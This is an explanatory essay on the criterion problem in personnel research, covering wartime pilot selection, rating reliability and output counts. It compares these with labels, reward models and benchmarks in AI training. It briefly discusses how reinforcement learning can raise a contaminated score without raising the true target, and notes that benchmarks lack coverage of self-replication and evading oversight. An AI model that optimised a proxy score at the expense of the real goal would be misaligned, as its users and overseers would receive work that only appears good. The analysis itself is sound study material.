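# Choosing what to train toward when the true target cannot be measured

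## The criterion problem and its counterpart in AI training

The criterion problem is the difficulty of finding a sound measure of how well people do their jobs. Psychologists who study work have struggled with it since the First World War, because most of what they do for employers, from hiring tests to training courses, depends on such a measure. To them, a *criterion* is the measure of success against which they judge something else, usually a test. AI developers face a closely related problem. They train a system toward a recorded outcome or a score, which usually stands in for something nobody can measure directly, such as how ill a patient is or whether a program does what its users need.

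### What a hiring test has to predict

Suppose a company hires people to answer customers' support requests, known as tickets. It has more applicants than places and wants to know whether a written test would help it choose. To find out, it gives the test to a group of new agents, waits some months, and compares their scores with how well they do the job. Psychologists call this *validating* the test, which they call the *predictor*. The comparison needs a second number for each agent, to stand for how well they do the job. The company uses the number of tickets each agent closes per day.

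With a test score and a criterion score for each person, an employer can calculate how well the test predicts the criterion. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991), part of a review of the US military's research on job performance, gives an example with invented figures for 400 people. Of the 100 with low test scores, 47 are unacceptable at the job, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. The correlation between test and criterion is 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, and the Council considers that a fairly ordinary result. Most employers would adopt such a test. But the criterion determines who counts as "unacceptable" or "superior". If the criterion is a count of closed tickets and it ranks the wrong agents highest, an employer using a test that predicts the count will tend to hire the wrong agents,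 and can't detect the problem from the correlation.

### The ultimate criterion

So the company ought to check the count as well. But Gottfredson (1991) explains in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* that while an employer can check a test against a criterion, there is generally no further standard for checking the criterion itself. She suggests asking a group of workers in the same job to propose ways to measure performance in it, to see how hard it is for them to agree on what good performance is.

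In a 1949 book, the psychologist Robert Thorndike called the missing standard the *ultimate criterion*, meaning everything an organisation finally wants from the people it selects or trains. He had already sorted criteria by their distance from the goal in *Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947), part of the Army Air Forces' account of its wartime research on aircrew. Passing or failing the first stage of flight school was an *immediate* criterion, and later grades and ratings were *intermediate* ones. Thorndike counted even a superior's rating from a combat theatre as intermediate, because the air force cared how well a man performed in combat and only incidentally how his superior rated him. An ultimate criterion usually has several parts (a bombardier also had to fire a gun) and is often hard to put into numbers. Because there is no higher standard to judge it by, people can settle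 on it only by reasoning about what they want.

Psychologists call the measure an employer uses in practice the *actual criterion*. The plainer terms *true target* and *working target* suit both personnel research and AI. For the support company, the true target is roughly that customers' problems get solved and stay solved at an acceptable cost. The working target is the number of tickets closed per day.

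The company could check its count against customers' ratings, then check the ratings against how often customers come back with the same problem, and so on. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the "infinite frustration" of relating every criterion to a more ultimate one. Instead of seeking a single master measure, it proposes gathering many pieces of evidence that a measure behaves as the thing it is named after should. It calls this *construct validity*. Its best example is the thermometer. People first trusted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold to the touch. It then proved steadier than touch, gave nearly the same melting points each time, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands. A working target can therefore become more reliable than the crude standard first used to justify it, as thermometers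 did, and people no longer check them by hand. But temperature had a good theory and many regular experiments behind it, and "good support work" has neither.

### A late start

Psychologists were slow to study the criterion as closely as the test. During the First World War they tested about 1.75 million American soldiers, and in the 1920s employers eagerly adopted similar tests. According to the National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991), employment tests in that decade failed fairly consistently to predict who would perform better, and one study found a negative correlation between intelligence scores and success in management. Such results may come from a bad test or a bad measure of success, and a researcher who has examined only the test cannot tell which.

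Bingham and Freyd were among the few who saw this early. In *Procedures in Employment Psychology* (1926), they insisted that any scientific study of selection needs dependable measures of actual accomplishment, and they described an investigation that failed for lack of a sound criterion. John Jenkins, a Navy psychologist, remarked in 1946 that a search of the literature from 1920 to 1940 would turn up hundreds of articles on constructing predictors and almost nothing on what they were supposed to predict. He had to face the question during the war, when his group tried to check pilot-selection tests against performance in combat as well as in flight school.

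The literature then grew quickly, and *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) reviews 75 years of it. Psychologists were still tempted to pick criteria that were easy to predict, since this was one way to get the high correlation they needed to show that a test worked. In 1952 a US Army survey of the field, the Adjutant General's Office's *Study of the Literature on Criteria*, listed "the most predictable criterion" as one recognised way of obtaining a criterion. Rains Wallace complained in 1965 that his colleagues had concentrated "on criteria that are predictable rather than appropriate". He added that they had persuaded their clients, and themselves, that the worst a selection method could do was fail to help, when it might well be turning away people who would have succeeded.

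### Deficiency, contamination and random error

Psychologists describe how a working target goes wrong in terms that go back largely to Brogden and Taylor's *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias* (1950). *Relevance* is the part of the working target that overlaps with the true one. *Deficiency* is whatever belongs to the true target but is missing from the working one. *Contamination* is whatever affects the working target but doesn't belong to the true one.

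Suppose a support agent named Ana closes 40 tickets a day and another named Ben closes 25. This count is deficient because it leaves out whether the problems stay solved. Within a week, 12 of Ana's 40 customers write again about the same problem, compared with 2 of Ben's 25, which leaves Ana with 28 lasting solutions a day and Ben with 23. The count is also contaminated by the difficulty of each queue. Ana handles forgotten passwords, where a typical agent manages 35 lasting solutions a day, while Ben handles disputed bills, where a typical agent manages 18. Ben is therefore well above the standard for his work, and Ana is below hers. The raw count is still relevant to the extent that it reflects product knowledge and steady work, since an agent with more of either will properly finish more tickets on the same queue.

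Deficiency and contamination often occur together. Because the count of closed tickets ignores returning customers, an agent can raise it by closing tickets early, and those premature closures then contaminate it. Careful measures can be deficient too. The Adjutant General's Office noted that objective records usually cover only part of a job, and that nobody can say exactly how that part relates to the whole.

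Real support work shows the same split between speed and lasting solutions. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which gave a randomly chosen group of its human chat agents an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses and solutions. Agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and received higher customer ratings, but the share of customers who returned with the same issue within three days did not change significantly. Among the agents who had been rated best before the experiment, service got faster, but ratings fell and more customers came back. A company that measured only chats per day would have counted this as an improvement. The return rate is also an imperfect measure, since customers who give up on getting help don't return either.

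Ben's ticket count also contains random error. He averages 25 tickets a day, but his count might be 19 on a day with a server failure or a run of long calls and 31 the next. *Reliability* is the degree to which a measure gives consistent results across days, raters or samples of work, and more data improves it. If Ben's daily count typically strays by 6 from his average, the mean of 25 working days will typically stray by only 1.2. Counting for longer does not, however, reduce the queue advantage. The Army Research Institute's *Study of the Literature on Criteria*, a companion report in the Army series, recommends collecting production records over a long period, which reduces random error, and making the units of work comparable for everyone or correcting for the difference, which addresses the queue advantage.

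A little algebra shows why the distinction matters for validating a test. Write the true target as T = R + D and the working target as W = R + C + E. Here R is the relevant part that both share, D is what the working target misses, C is contamination and E is random error. (Real measures seldom add up this neatly.) Let X be the test score. The covariance, which is the correlation before scaling, then splits as follows:

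cov(X, W) = cov(X, R) + cov(X, C)

cov(X, T) = cov(X, R) + cov(X, D)

E drops out because random error is unrelated to the test. A validation study estimates the upper line, but the company wants to know the lower one. The two differ by cov(X, C) − cov(X, D). Contamination therefore distorts the estimate most when it is related to the test, and deficiency does the most harm when the missing part is related to the test. The National Research Council reaches the same conclusion, citing Brogden and Taylor.

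Random error still shrinks the correlation, because it makes the working target more variable. The correlation is multiplied by the square root of the reliability. A test that would correlate 0.50 with an error-free count correlates only 0.40 if the count's reliability is 0.64. But a larger sample lets the researcher estimate the weaker correlation precisely, so Thorndike considered high reliability convenient and relevance indispensable. He warned that a vocabulary test might predict grades in gunnery school quite well and be useless for picking combat gunners. The support company could make the same mistake. If its managers give the easy queue to people who come across as confident, an interview that scores confidence will predict tickets closed, even in a very large sample, whether or not confident people solve more problems. If the managers assign queues at random instead, the queues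 are still unfair to Ben, but they only add random error to the study of the interview.

SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the American professional society for the field, lists two other problems from Brogden and Taylor's scheme alongside deficiency and contamination. One is unequal units, as when going from 10 tickets a day to 20 may be worth far more than going from 40 to 50. The other is bad weighting when an employer combines several measures into one score.

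The word "contamination" has several meanings. In the discussion of targets, it has Brogden and Taylor's broad meaning. SIOP illustrates a narrower one with a supervisor who has seen an employee's test score and lets it influence the performance rating, so that the predictor affects the criterion. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) applies this narrower sense to AI systems that estimate depression from the same interview that produced the diagnosis, which inflates the agreement between estimate and diagnosis. In machine learning, the word usually means that a model has already seen a test's questions during training, as in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

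### Where AI developers use a target

In *supervised learning* the working target is a *label*, the recorded outcome that a model learns to reproduce. Suppose the support company wants software that forecasts which tickets an agent will resolve at the first attempt. It collects old tickets and labels each one "resolved" if the agent closed it and "unresolved" otherwise. The model guesses the label for a ticket, a formula called the loss measures how far the guess is from the label, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. It repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. The procedure never uses the true target, so if agents closed tickets that they had not solved, the model learns to forecast closing. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, therefore treat the choice of label as a measurement problem and advise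 practitioners to look for existing research on a concept before improvising a way to label it. The label corresponds to the criterion score in a personnel validation study, and the model corresponds to the test.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system without recorded right answers. Suppose a company wants an AI system to answer customers' support tickets. The system tries out replies, and a program gives each one a number, called the *reward signal*. Training then makes replies with higher numbers more likely. The reward might be 1 if the ticket closes without another message and 0 otherwise. An employer does something similar by paying a bonus for each ticket closed.

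Often no program can produce a sensible number, because the quality at stake is tact, say, or clarity. Developers then build a *reward model*. They show people two replies to the same customer and ask which is better, and they train a second model to give every reply a score that fits those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

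where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. The reward model can then score millions of replies that no person ever reads. Personnel researchers also had judges compare workers in pairs, so the raw material is familiar. The closest counterpart of the reward model itself would be a scoring key that a firm fits to its supervisors' past judgments and then applies to workers the supervisors have never met. Contamination can enter twice, once when people judge and again when the model generalises from their judgments.

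Finally, developers choose between finished models by *evaluation score*, the result on a fixed set of tasks called a *benchmark*. The counterpart in hiring is the work-sample test, in which applicants do a piece of the job. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) ranks work samples among the more valid predictors of job performance but adds, citing research in education, that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another.

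A recent benchmark, *CoworkerBench* (2026), is almost literally a work sample. AI agents work through simulated office days among simulated colleagues, and an AI judge checks what they have done. A second judge agreed with 96.6 per cent of its verdicts on individual checks, which is excellent reliability but does not establish relevance. Evidence on relevance comes from professionals who did the agent's job in the simulation. Working alone, they met only 39.6 per cent of the checks. They explained 286 of their misses, and in 204 of those cases they thought they would, or probably would, have met the check in their own jobs. They may have overestimated themselves, but the figure suggests that part of the score reflects the unfamiliar setting rather than competence at office work.

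Benchmarks can also be deficient collectively. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with a list of capabilities drawn from the European Union's AI Act. The tendency to hallucinate, or make things up, accounted for 61.6 per cent of the relevant coverage, while self-replication and evading human oversight had no coverage.

A psychologist would treat an evaluation score as a predictor, which still needs checking against performance on the job. A developer who releases whichever model scores highest treats the score as the criterion. The distinction between predictor and criterion is not always sharp. Thorndike described a gunnery test that seemed about as close to combat as anything in the training programme, and he thought it futile to "validate" the test against training grades that were no better.

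### Checking with a measure and pushing on it

One large difference is that psychologists mostly used a criterion to check a predictor, whereas reinforcement learning uses the working target to change behaviour. The support company records tickets closed, computes a correlation and decides whether to keep its test. If it does nothing else with the count, agents have no special reason to change how they work, and the count stays about as relevant as it was. Reinforcement learning works more like a bonus scheme, but with much stronger pressure. Each round of training changes the system's behaviour in whatever way raises W, and an increase in C counts as much as an increase in R. This pressure can change what W measures. Supervised learning falls between the two, because the labels stay fixed while the model learns to match them, including their errors.

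Personnel research did have its own cases of pushing on a measure, since employers also tie pay and promotion to measures of performance. Gottfredson treats the issues as basically the same whether a criterion is used to select tests or to reward workers, with one difference. Given enough people, an unreliable criterion will select the same tests as a reliable one, but a firm that uses it to reward workers directly will pay some of them for luck. She also asks of every measure whether extensive use would change its validity or reliability. She calls this property susceptibility to compromise and remarks that earlier writers on criteria had left it implicit. Leaving it implicit was mostly harmless when a measure was used only to check tests.

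## Selecting wartime pilots by whether they finished training

When Germany occupied France in June 1940, the US War Department announced plans to train 7,000 pilots and 3,600 bombardiers and navigators. By the autumn of 1941 the Army Air Forces wanted 30,000 pilots a year. Between 1926 and 1935, about 61 per cent of air cadets had failed flight training, even though admission required two years of college and a strict physical examination. The Army and the Navy therefore brought in psychologists to write tests. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) ranks the wartime programmes among the triumphs of applied psychology and reports that the Army's alone had more than 1,000 psychologists and assistants at its height.

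The services wanted men who would be effective in combat, but they chose their tests by how well the tests predicted who would finish flight training. Late in the war, psychologists in both services also managed to compare test scores with measures closer to combat effectiveness.

### Why the services settled for graduation

Thorndike explains why the Army's psychologists did not use performance in combat as their target. A man they tested might not see action for a long time, and the psychologists reached the combat theatres only late in the war. The records there were incomplete, differed from place to place and were hard to use. The effort was also small, with 16 officers and 31 enlisted men on its five main projects, according to Pronko (1949) in *Psychological research in the theatres of war*, a review of the official volume on this work.

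Graduation, by contrast, was on record for every cadet. It was also a plausible stand-in for combat performance, since the schools taught the skills that combat flying required, and men who learned them quickly would probably do better later on. Moreover, a man who failed had used up a training place and would never fly in combat. Thorndike raises the objection that some of the men who failed might have made good combat pilots, in which case the schools were at fault and ought to change. He grants that this is true in the long run, but a service in the middle of a war had to pick men who would get through the schools it had.

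The standard for graduating also varied. The schools eliminated about 38 per cent of one class in primary training, the first stage of flying, and about 12 per cent of a later one. Thorndike thought that the line between passing and failing depended on local and temporary conditions. He also suspected that as better men arrived, and the schools were still under pressure to fail a set proportion, they increasingly failed men for reasons other than flying skill. Graduation was therefore contaminated by administrative pressure, and it was also deficient because it did not reflect abilities that combat required but training did not.

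### 1,311 men sent in regardless of their scores

The Army combined its test results into a score from 1 to 9, called a *stanine* (short for "standard nine"), for each aircrew job. By 1943 it was turning away men with low scores, so nobody could see how they would have done in training. That May the psychologists proposed sending more than a thousand applicants into pilot training whatever their scores.

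Flanagan (1948), in *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces*, recalls that several officers objected to the study. They argued that the procedures seemed to work, that a study might reveal serious defects in them, and that research of this kind belonged in peacetime. One officer pointed out that the psychologists were also asking for higher minimum scores at the same time. The psychologists won by arguing that they could not improve the tests further without such a check. They had statistical methods for estimating how the rejected men would have done, but nobody had tested the assumptions behind those methods. DuBois (1947), in *The Classification Program*, adds that actual results convince people more than calculations do, especially laymen.

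From August 1943, about 40 examining boards let applicants skip a college course and start flying sooner. The boards took those who accepted the offer and passed the physical examination, whatever their score on a preliminary written test, which about 42 per cent had failed. The men then took the same aptitude tests as everyone else, but the Army left their stanines off the service records sent to the training schools. Ordinary cadets' records showed their stanines, and an instructor who knows that a cadet scored 2 may expect him to fail and grade him accordingly. Withholding the scores prevented contamination in SIOP's narrow sense.

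Of the 1,311 recruits, 1,143 reached preflight school and 265 earned their wings. Nearly 600 failed because they flew badly. The National Research Council counts as failures the men who left for poor flying, out of fear or at their own request. By that count, 100 per cent of men in the lowest test score band failed, compared with 23.9 per cent in the highest. Education, which the Army had relied on before the war, was a much weaker predictor.

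Thorndike reports a correlation of 0.64 between the pilot stanine and success in training for 1,036 of the men. His method treats passing and failing as falling above or below a cutoff on a continuous scale of skill, which gives a higher figure than the usual formula. That formula would give roughly 0.47, still above the 0.40 that the Council considers fairly ordinary.

The Office of the Air Surgeon's wartime brochure *Selection and Classification of Aircrew Officers* has the heading "Careful selection means better pilots, bombardiers, and navigators", but the experiment had shown that careful selection produced more graduates.

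### Asking combat pilots whom they would fly with

To check the Navy's tests against combat, John Jenkins and his colleagues began interviewing pilots in the Pacific fleet in 1943 and started collecting data in earnest in the autumn of 1944. They asked groups of combat pilots to write down names. Carrier pilots, for example, imagined being assigned to another air group and named two men, "living or dead", on whom they would be glad to fly wing, meaning follow the man's lead, and two whom they would not want flying wing on them. They marked their reasons on a checklist drawn up from interviews with more than 800 pilots who had completed a combat tour.

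The 2,872 experienced combat pilots who took part named 4,325 men. Jenkins died before the analysis was complete, and a National Research Council committee finished the report, published in 1950. The committee concluded that none of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted the combat measures "to any marked degree". It reached the same conclusion about the Army's programme, which had compared test scores with photographs of bomb strikes, administrative actions and ratings of combat effectiveness.

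Jenkins had already drawn the general lesson in a 1946 article, "Validity for what?". He wrote that psychologists had learned in the war that criteria do not come ready-made, and that making a good one could be as hard as making a good test. Cronbach and Meehl later listed the article as a forerunner of their idea of construct validity.

### How selection shrinks a correlation

The committee's conclusion is easy to overstate, partly because the pilots in the Pacific had already passed the Navy's selection and finished training. A correlation depends on how much people differ, and these men differed much less than the original applicants. Psychologists call this *restriction of range*.

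The Army's experiment shows how large the effect can be. Among the 1,036 men, Thorndike picked out the 136 who would have met the standards at the end of the war, which required a pass on the preliminary examination and a high pilot stanine. The correlation between stanine and success in training was 0.64 for all the men but only 0.18 for the 136. For a test of mechanical principles, it was 0.44 for all the men and 0.03 for the 136. A researcher who had seen only the 136 might well have discarded the mechanical test as worthless, even though it had helped to select them.

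In the simplest case, where the selection used only the score under study, a standard formula estimates the correlation among all applicants:

R = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Here r is the correlation among the men who remain, and k is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those who remain. If selection cuts the spread from 2 points to 0.8, k is 2.5, and a correlation of 0.18 becomes about 0.42. This is a large correction, but the result is still well below the 0.64 in the full group. The 136 men are too few to give a precise figure, and they had passed two hurdles. The formula also assumes that success means the same thing in both groups, which Thorndike doubted because the schools had failure quotas.

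A correlation of exactly zero stays at zero however large k is, so restriction of range can't turn a useless score into a useful one. But it can make a useful test look weak. Suppose a test correlated 0.50 with true combat effectiveness among all applicants. With k at 2.5, the correlation among the selected men would be about 0.22. If the combat measure had a reliability of 0.50, random error would reduce it further, to about 0.16. Few people would call that a marked relationship, yet the test would be well worth using. Some tests may therefore have helped to pick good combat pilots despite the committee's finding. But the finding does show that nobody had demonstrated this, and that the strong results from the training schools weren't enough to demonstrate it.

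### Nominations are opinions too

Jenkins's questions were better than most. The pilots were judging men whose flying they knew, and they had good reason to care who flew beside them. They could also name men who had been killed in combat, so the study did not leave those men out. And comparing only the best and the worst should make a difference easier to detect than including everyone in between.

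Still, the measure was a colleague's opinion rather than a record of what a man did in combat, and about 60 per cent of the 4,325 nominees had only one nomination. The two questions also concerned different roles. The favourable one was about choosing a leader and the unfavourable one about choosing a wingman, and a poor leader might be a dependable wingman.

Even when several pilots named the same man, they may have been repeating his reputation. Thorndike makes this point about Army ratings. Judges at the same station had usually heard the same things about a man, so their agreement was weak evidence of how he flew. He also describes instructors who rated bomber commanders in training on about ten traits and said how much each trait mattered for the job. They ranked likeableness last, yet it correlated more closely with their overall ratings than any other trait did. Combat pilots choosing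 a wingman may have been less swayed by likeableness, but we cannot tell from the nominations alone.

Two decades later, the Navy was still looking for a measure of combat performance. *Development of an Aviation Combat Criterion* (Rickus and Berkshire, 1968) reports interviews with veteran aviators, flight officers and flight surgeons, the doctors attached to the aviators. The interviews pointed to the flight surgeon as the best single person to identify unsatisfactory men, so a measure based on them would still have depended on someone's judgment.

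### Counting bombs instead

Objective performance scores seem like a solution because they leave little room for a judge's prejudices. A bombardier's job is to hit the target, and the Army recorded the average distance between the target and where its bombardier students' bombs fell, called *circular error*. Thorndike rated such scores highly for relevance.

But a student's bombing error on some missions barely predicted his error on others. The median reliability across the researchers' estimates was 0.08, and a few estimates were below zero. Almost all of the difference between one bombardier's average and another's was noise. Wind, visibility, the adjustment of the bombsight and even small variations between practice bombs all affected the result. The pilot also affected it because he had to hold the aircraft steady, and other studies indicated that circular error depended as much on him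 as on the bombardier.

In mid-1945 Army psychologists tried to remove some of this noise with an experiment that controlled the aircraft, the pilot, the bombsight, the altitude and the length of the bombing run. They planned 450 drops for each of 100 students, but the war ended after about 70. In an analysis of 45 bombs from each of 94 men, results from odd and even missions correlated 0.05, and results from the first and second halves of the missions correlated 0.16.

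More data would help, but a great deal of it. If one record has a reliability of 0.08, a record n times as long has a reliability of

0.08n / (1 + 0.08(n − 1))

To reach 0.64, each student would need about 20 times as many missions. Until then his average says next to nothing about him personally.

The same count is more useful for checking a test on a large group. A test that correlated 0.50 with real bombing skill would correlate about 0.14 with these records. A study of 400 men would usually detect that correlation, provided high and low scorers had similar pilots and weather.

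Bombing scores were somewhat more reliable when Thorndike looked at whole crews that stayed together. This helps with comparing crews, but it is less useful for judging the bombardier, because part of the extra consistency comes from having the same pilot on every flight. The pilot's effect no longer averages out, and an effect that stays the same from mission to mission makes a score more reliable even when it doesn't reflect the bombardier's skill.

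Navigators presented the opposite problem. In one class of about 300, their examination grades had a reliability of 0.90, estimated by comparing odd weeks with even ones. Psychologists also tested navigation in the air. Students flew the same course in formation while two qualified navigators in the lead aircraft recorded the correct positions, which were compared with the students' logs to measure each student's error. Errors on one mission were essentially useless for predicting errors on the next. Errors within a single mission agreed considerably better, so estimating reliability by splitting one flight in half would have made the measure look much more reliable than it was.

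Thorndike reports these reliabilities:

| Measure | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Navigators' examination grades | 0.90 |
| Navigators' flight grades | 0.72 |
| Pilots' hits in air-to-air gunnery, 1,200 rounds | 0.63 |
| Bombardiers' circular error | 0.08 (median) |
| Navigators' position errors on formation flights | −0.16 to 0.13 |

The gunnery figure shows that an objective count need not be mostly noise. But a researcher choosing a criterion for navigators from this table would take the examinations and drop the logs, even though the navigator's job is to find the aircraft's position. The logs were unusable as they stood, because a score with no reliability cannot correlate with anything. Thorndike considered academic grades more defensible for navigators than for pilots, since navigation involves a lot of calculation, but he still thought their chief drawback was doubtful relevance. In the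 1980s the armed services tried something between examinations and logs, building standardised hands-on tests of ordinary military jobs. The National Research Council regards these tests as the closest a criterion has come to actual job performance.

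## Supervisor ratings against measured output

Few employers can build hands-on tests like those the armed services developed in the 1980s. Employers usually judge performance in ordinary jobs by a supervisor's rating or a count of output, such as sales, parts made or tickets closed. Psychologists have argued about the two for most of the field's history. They have tended to say they prefer counts but use ratings, which the National Research Council calls the most widely used criterion in industrial personnel research. The argument now extends to AI because companies train hiring software to predict what supervisors will think of an applicant.

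### The case for ratings and the case for counts

A supervisor at the support company knows that Ben handles disputed bills, spends part of each day helping newer agents, and last month talked an angry customer out of leaving. His ticket count reflects none of this. A rating can in principle cover the whole job, including the parts nobody thought to record, and a supervisor can make allowances for a hard queue or a broken computer. Ratings also work for jobs with no obvious output to count, such as managing a team.

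But a supervisor's general impression of a worker may influence the scores he gives for specific qualities. In 1920 Edward Thorndike, Robert Thorndike's father, noticed that when army officers rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, the four scores agreed too closely to be separate judgments. He called this influence *halo*. If Ana's supervisor thinks well of her because she closes so many tickets, he may also give her high marks for teamwork he has never observed. Halo is hard to prove from the scores alone, since good qualities often do go together. An agent who knows the product well, for example, will probably be both faster and more accurate.

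Supervisors also differ in *severity* and *leniency*, the consistent tendency to score low or high. Suppose one gives her team an average of 4.3 out of 5 and another gives his team 3.5. The company could subtract each supervisor's average, but if the first team really is better, this also removes a true difference. Nor does it correct for a supervisor who likes some team members more than others. The National Research Council mentions research suggesting that raters tend to favour people of their own race. To reduce such errors, psychologists designed behaviourally anchored scales, which describe the conduct each score stands for. Yet people tend to give one global judgment however detailed the form, so ratings can be deficient, missing parts of performance, as well as contaminated by bias.

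A count avoids many of these problems. The ticketing software adds one to Ana's total whether or not her supervisor likes her, and two clerks who read the same log will report the same number. Ben can check his figure and dispute a mistake. But Gottfredson reports that critics found production records and sales figures deficient and contaminated, and the ticket count is too. A mediocre salesman in a rich territory may outsell a good one in a poor territory, and a machinist with a new lathe will turn out more parts than an equally skilled colleague with an old one. Luck also matters, especially where a few large orders make up most of a year's sales. An employer can adjust for territory, but someone has to decide how much each territory is worth, which brings back some of the judgment the count was supposed to avoid.

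### How far ratings and counts agree

In 1986 Robert Heneman combined 23 studies that had both supervisor ratings and output measures for the same workers. After correcting for random error, he found an average correlation of 0.27. Bommer, Johnson and Rich (1994), in *An Extension of Heneman's Meta-Analysis of Objective and Subjective Measures of Performance*, concluded that ratings and output measures are related but not good substitutes for each other. Bommer and four colleagues published a fuller analysis in 1995 and found a corrected correlation of 0.389.

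Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which for 0.389 is about 15 per cent. If both measures follow a bell curve, the worker with the higher output in a randomly chosen pair also has the higher rating about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The 0.389 figure estimates how well ratings and output would agree without random error, so collecting more ratings and longer records wouldn't close the gap. To a large extent, the two measure different things. The 1995 analysis found much closer agreement when both measured the same aspect of the work, for example when researchers compared supervisors' ratings of how much people produced with the amount they produced. This suggests that supervisors do notice output, but when asked about performance in general, they also consider other things, some of which may be part of the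 job.

The disagreement between ratings and output sometimes makes little difference when choosing a hiring test. Hoffman, Nathan and Holden (1991) compared several criteria for five mental ability tests in a study of 212 maintenance, mechanical and field service workers. Supervisor ratings and productivity counts had similar correlations with the tests, as earlier research on clerical workers had also found, so an employer would have adopted the tests on either evidence. But two criteria can correlate equally with a test and still rank the workers differently, which would change who received bonuses based on them. The result might also not hold for other kinds of test. A measure of friendliness could easily predict ratings better than it predicts output, and the employer would then have to decide whether friendliness was part of the job.

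### How far supervisors agree with one another

Since a rating depends on who gives it, researchers ask two supervisors to rate the same workers and correlate the scores to get the *interrater reliability*. For years the standard figure was 0.52, from a 1996 meta-analysis by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt that covered 40 samples and 14,650 people. In the same analysis, the same supervisor's ratings at different times correlated much more strongly, at about 0.81. Supervisors therefore tend to have settled views of their workers, but two supervisors may well disagree about the same worker.

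Psychologists use the 0.52 figure to correct the results of validation studies. If supervisors disagree only because of random error, even a perfect test of job performance would have a correlation of just 0.72 (the square root of 0.52) with one supervisor's ratings. They therefore divide the observed correlation by 0.72, which turns 0.25 into 0.35.

In 2014 LeBreton, Scherer and James criticized this practice. They thought that 0.52 was too low, which would make the correction too large, and that the corrected figures implied that employers could predict an implausibly large share of the differences in performance. They also questioned correcting at all, because if supervisors really agree so little, their ratings are a poor criterion, and dividing by 0.72 doesn't improve them.

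Shen, Cucina and colleagues, in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, replied that other researchers had estimated the reliability at between 0.45 and 0.60. They also pointed out that the correction multiplies every test's correlation by the same factor, 1.39, so an employer choosing between tests will make the same choice with or without it. In their comparison, mental ability tests and work samples rank near the top and handwriting analysis near the bottom, whether the assumed reliability is 0.52 or 0.80.

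The disagreement between supervisors may not be error. One may see how Ben treats customers while the other sees how he treats colleagues, and both may be right. Shen and colleagues answer that an employer hires people to work under many possible supervisors, and should therefore care about the part of a rating that supervisors share. This is reasonable if the shared part is performance. But supervisors can also agree because they share a prejudice or, like the Army's wartime judges, have heard the same things about someone, and the correction treats that agreement as true performance.

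Averaging the ratings of several supervisors reduces only some of the error. The reliability rises from 0.52 with one supervisor to 0.68 with two and 0.76 with three. Their individual quirks tend to cancel out, but any prejudice they share stays in the average.

The standard figure has since gone up. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024), by Zhou and colleagues, gives 0.65 across 132 samples. Its method prevents very large studies from dominating the result, which matters because a single study had supplied most of the people in the 1996 analysis. The reliability was 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other workers, and Zhou and colleagues advise against using one overall average. Correcting for a reliability of 0.65 raises an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.31, compared with 0.35 under the old figure, so hiring tests look somewhat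 less effective than before. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues had already lowered the average validity of many hiring methods by 0.10 to 0.20, after finding that psychologists had often overcorrected for restriction of range. Most of the methods that had ranked high stayed high, with structured interviews now at the top.

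*The moderating influence of job performance dimensions on convergence* (2002) found that raters at the same level of an organisation disagree with each other roughly as much as raters at different levels do, even though supervisors and peers see different sides of a worker. Supervisors and peers seemed to mean the same thing by productivity, effort and leadership, though not by interpersonal competence. Low agreement between them had more to do with how hard a quality was to rate. Workers' ratings of themselves also differ from their supervisors' ratings. In *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, the correlation between the two was only 0.22, or 0.34 after correction.

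### Hands-on tests as a benchmark

Comparing ratings with counts, or with other ratings, doesn't show which is closer to the true target. In the 1980s the US military tried to settle such questions with a better measure. The services had been checking their enlistment tests, by then a set of ten written tests called the ASVAB, against performance in training, as they had during the war. They measured that performance mostly with written exams. The Job Performance Measurement Project aimed instead to measure how well people did their actual jobs and, if possible, to base enlistment standards on the results. Gottfredson counts at least 16 kinds of measure in the project. Seven covered specific tasks, and the other nine were ratings from three sources at three levels of detail.

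The project used hands-on tests as the benchmark for cheaper measures. Examiners scored a Marine rifleman, for example, as he found his way across country, gave first aid, threw grenades and fired live ammunition. Everyone in a job did the same tasks, which removed much of the unfairness of an ordinary output count, since nobody had an easier territory. Because examiners scored specific tasks, their general impressions also had less influence than they do in an overall rating.

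The scores varied roughly as a measure of skill should. Among 7,093 people in 23 jobs, average scores rose with experience and with scores on the military's general entrance test. After more than three years of service, people in the lowest aptitude group still scored slightly below the highest group's first-year average. The entrance test correlated positively with the benchmark in all 23 jobs, whereas the wartime comparisons with combat had been disappointing. The median correlation was 0.26, or 0.38 after correction for restriction of range.

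Still, the benchmark was imperfect. When riflemen repeated the tests, their scores correlated at 0.73 for land navigation but only about 0.20 for the squad's automatic weapon. A rifleman's total also depended on how much weight experts gave each task. Even when examiners score carefully, a test of a few tasks can miss important parts of a job.

The National Research Council reports how other measures correlated with the hands-on scores:

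| Measure | Jobs | Correlation with hands-on score |
|---|---|---|
| Interview about how to do a task | 3 in the Air Force | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| Written test of job knowledge | 15 in the Army, Marines and Navy | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Written test of course content | 9 in the Army | 0.14 to 0.58 |
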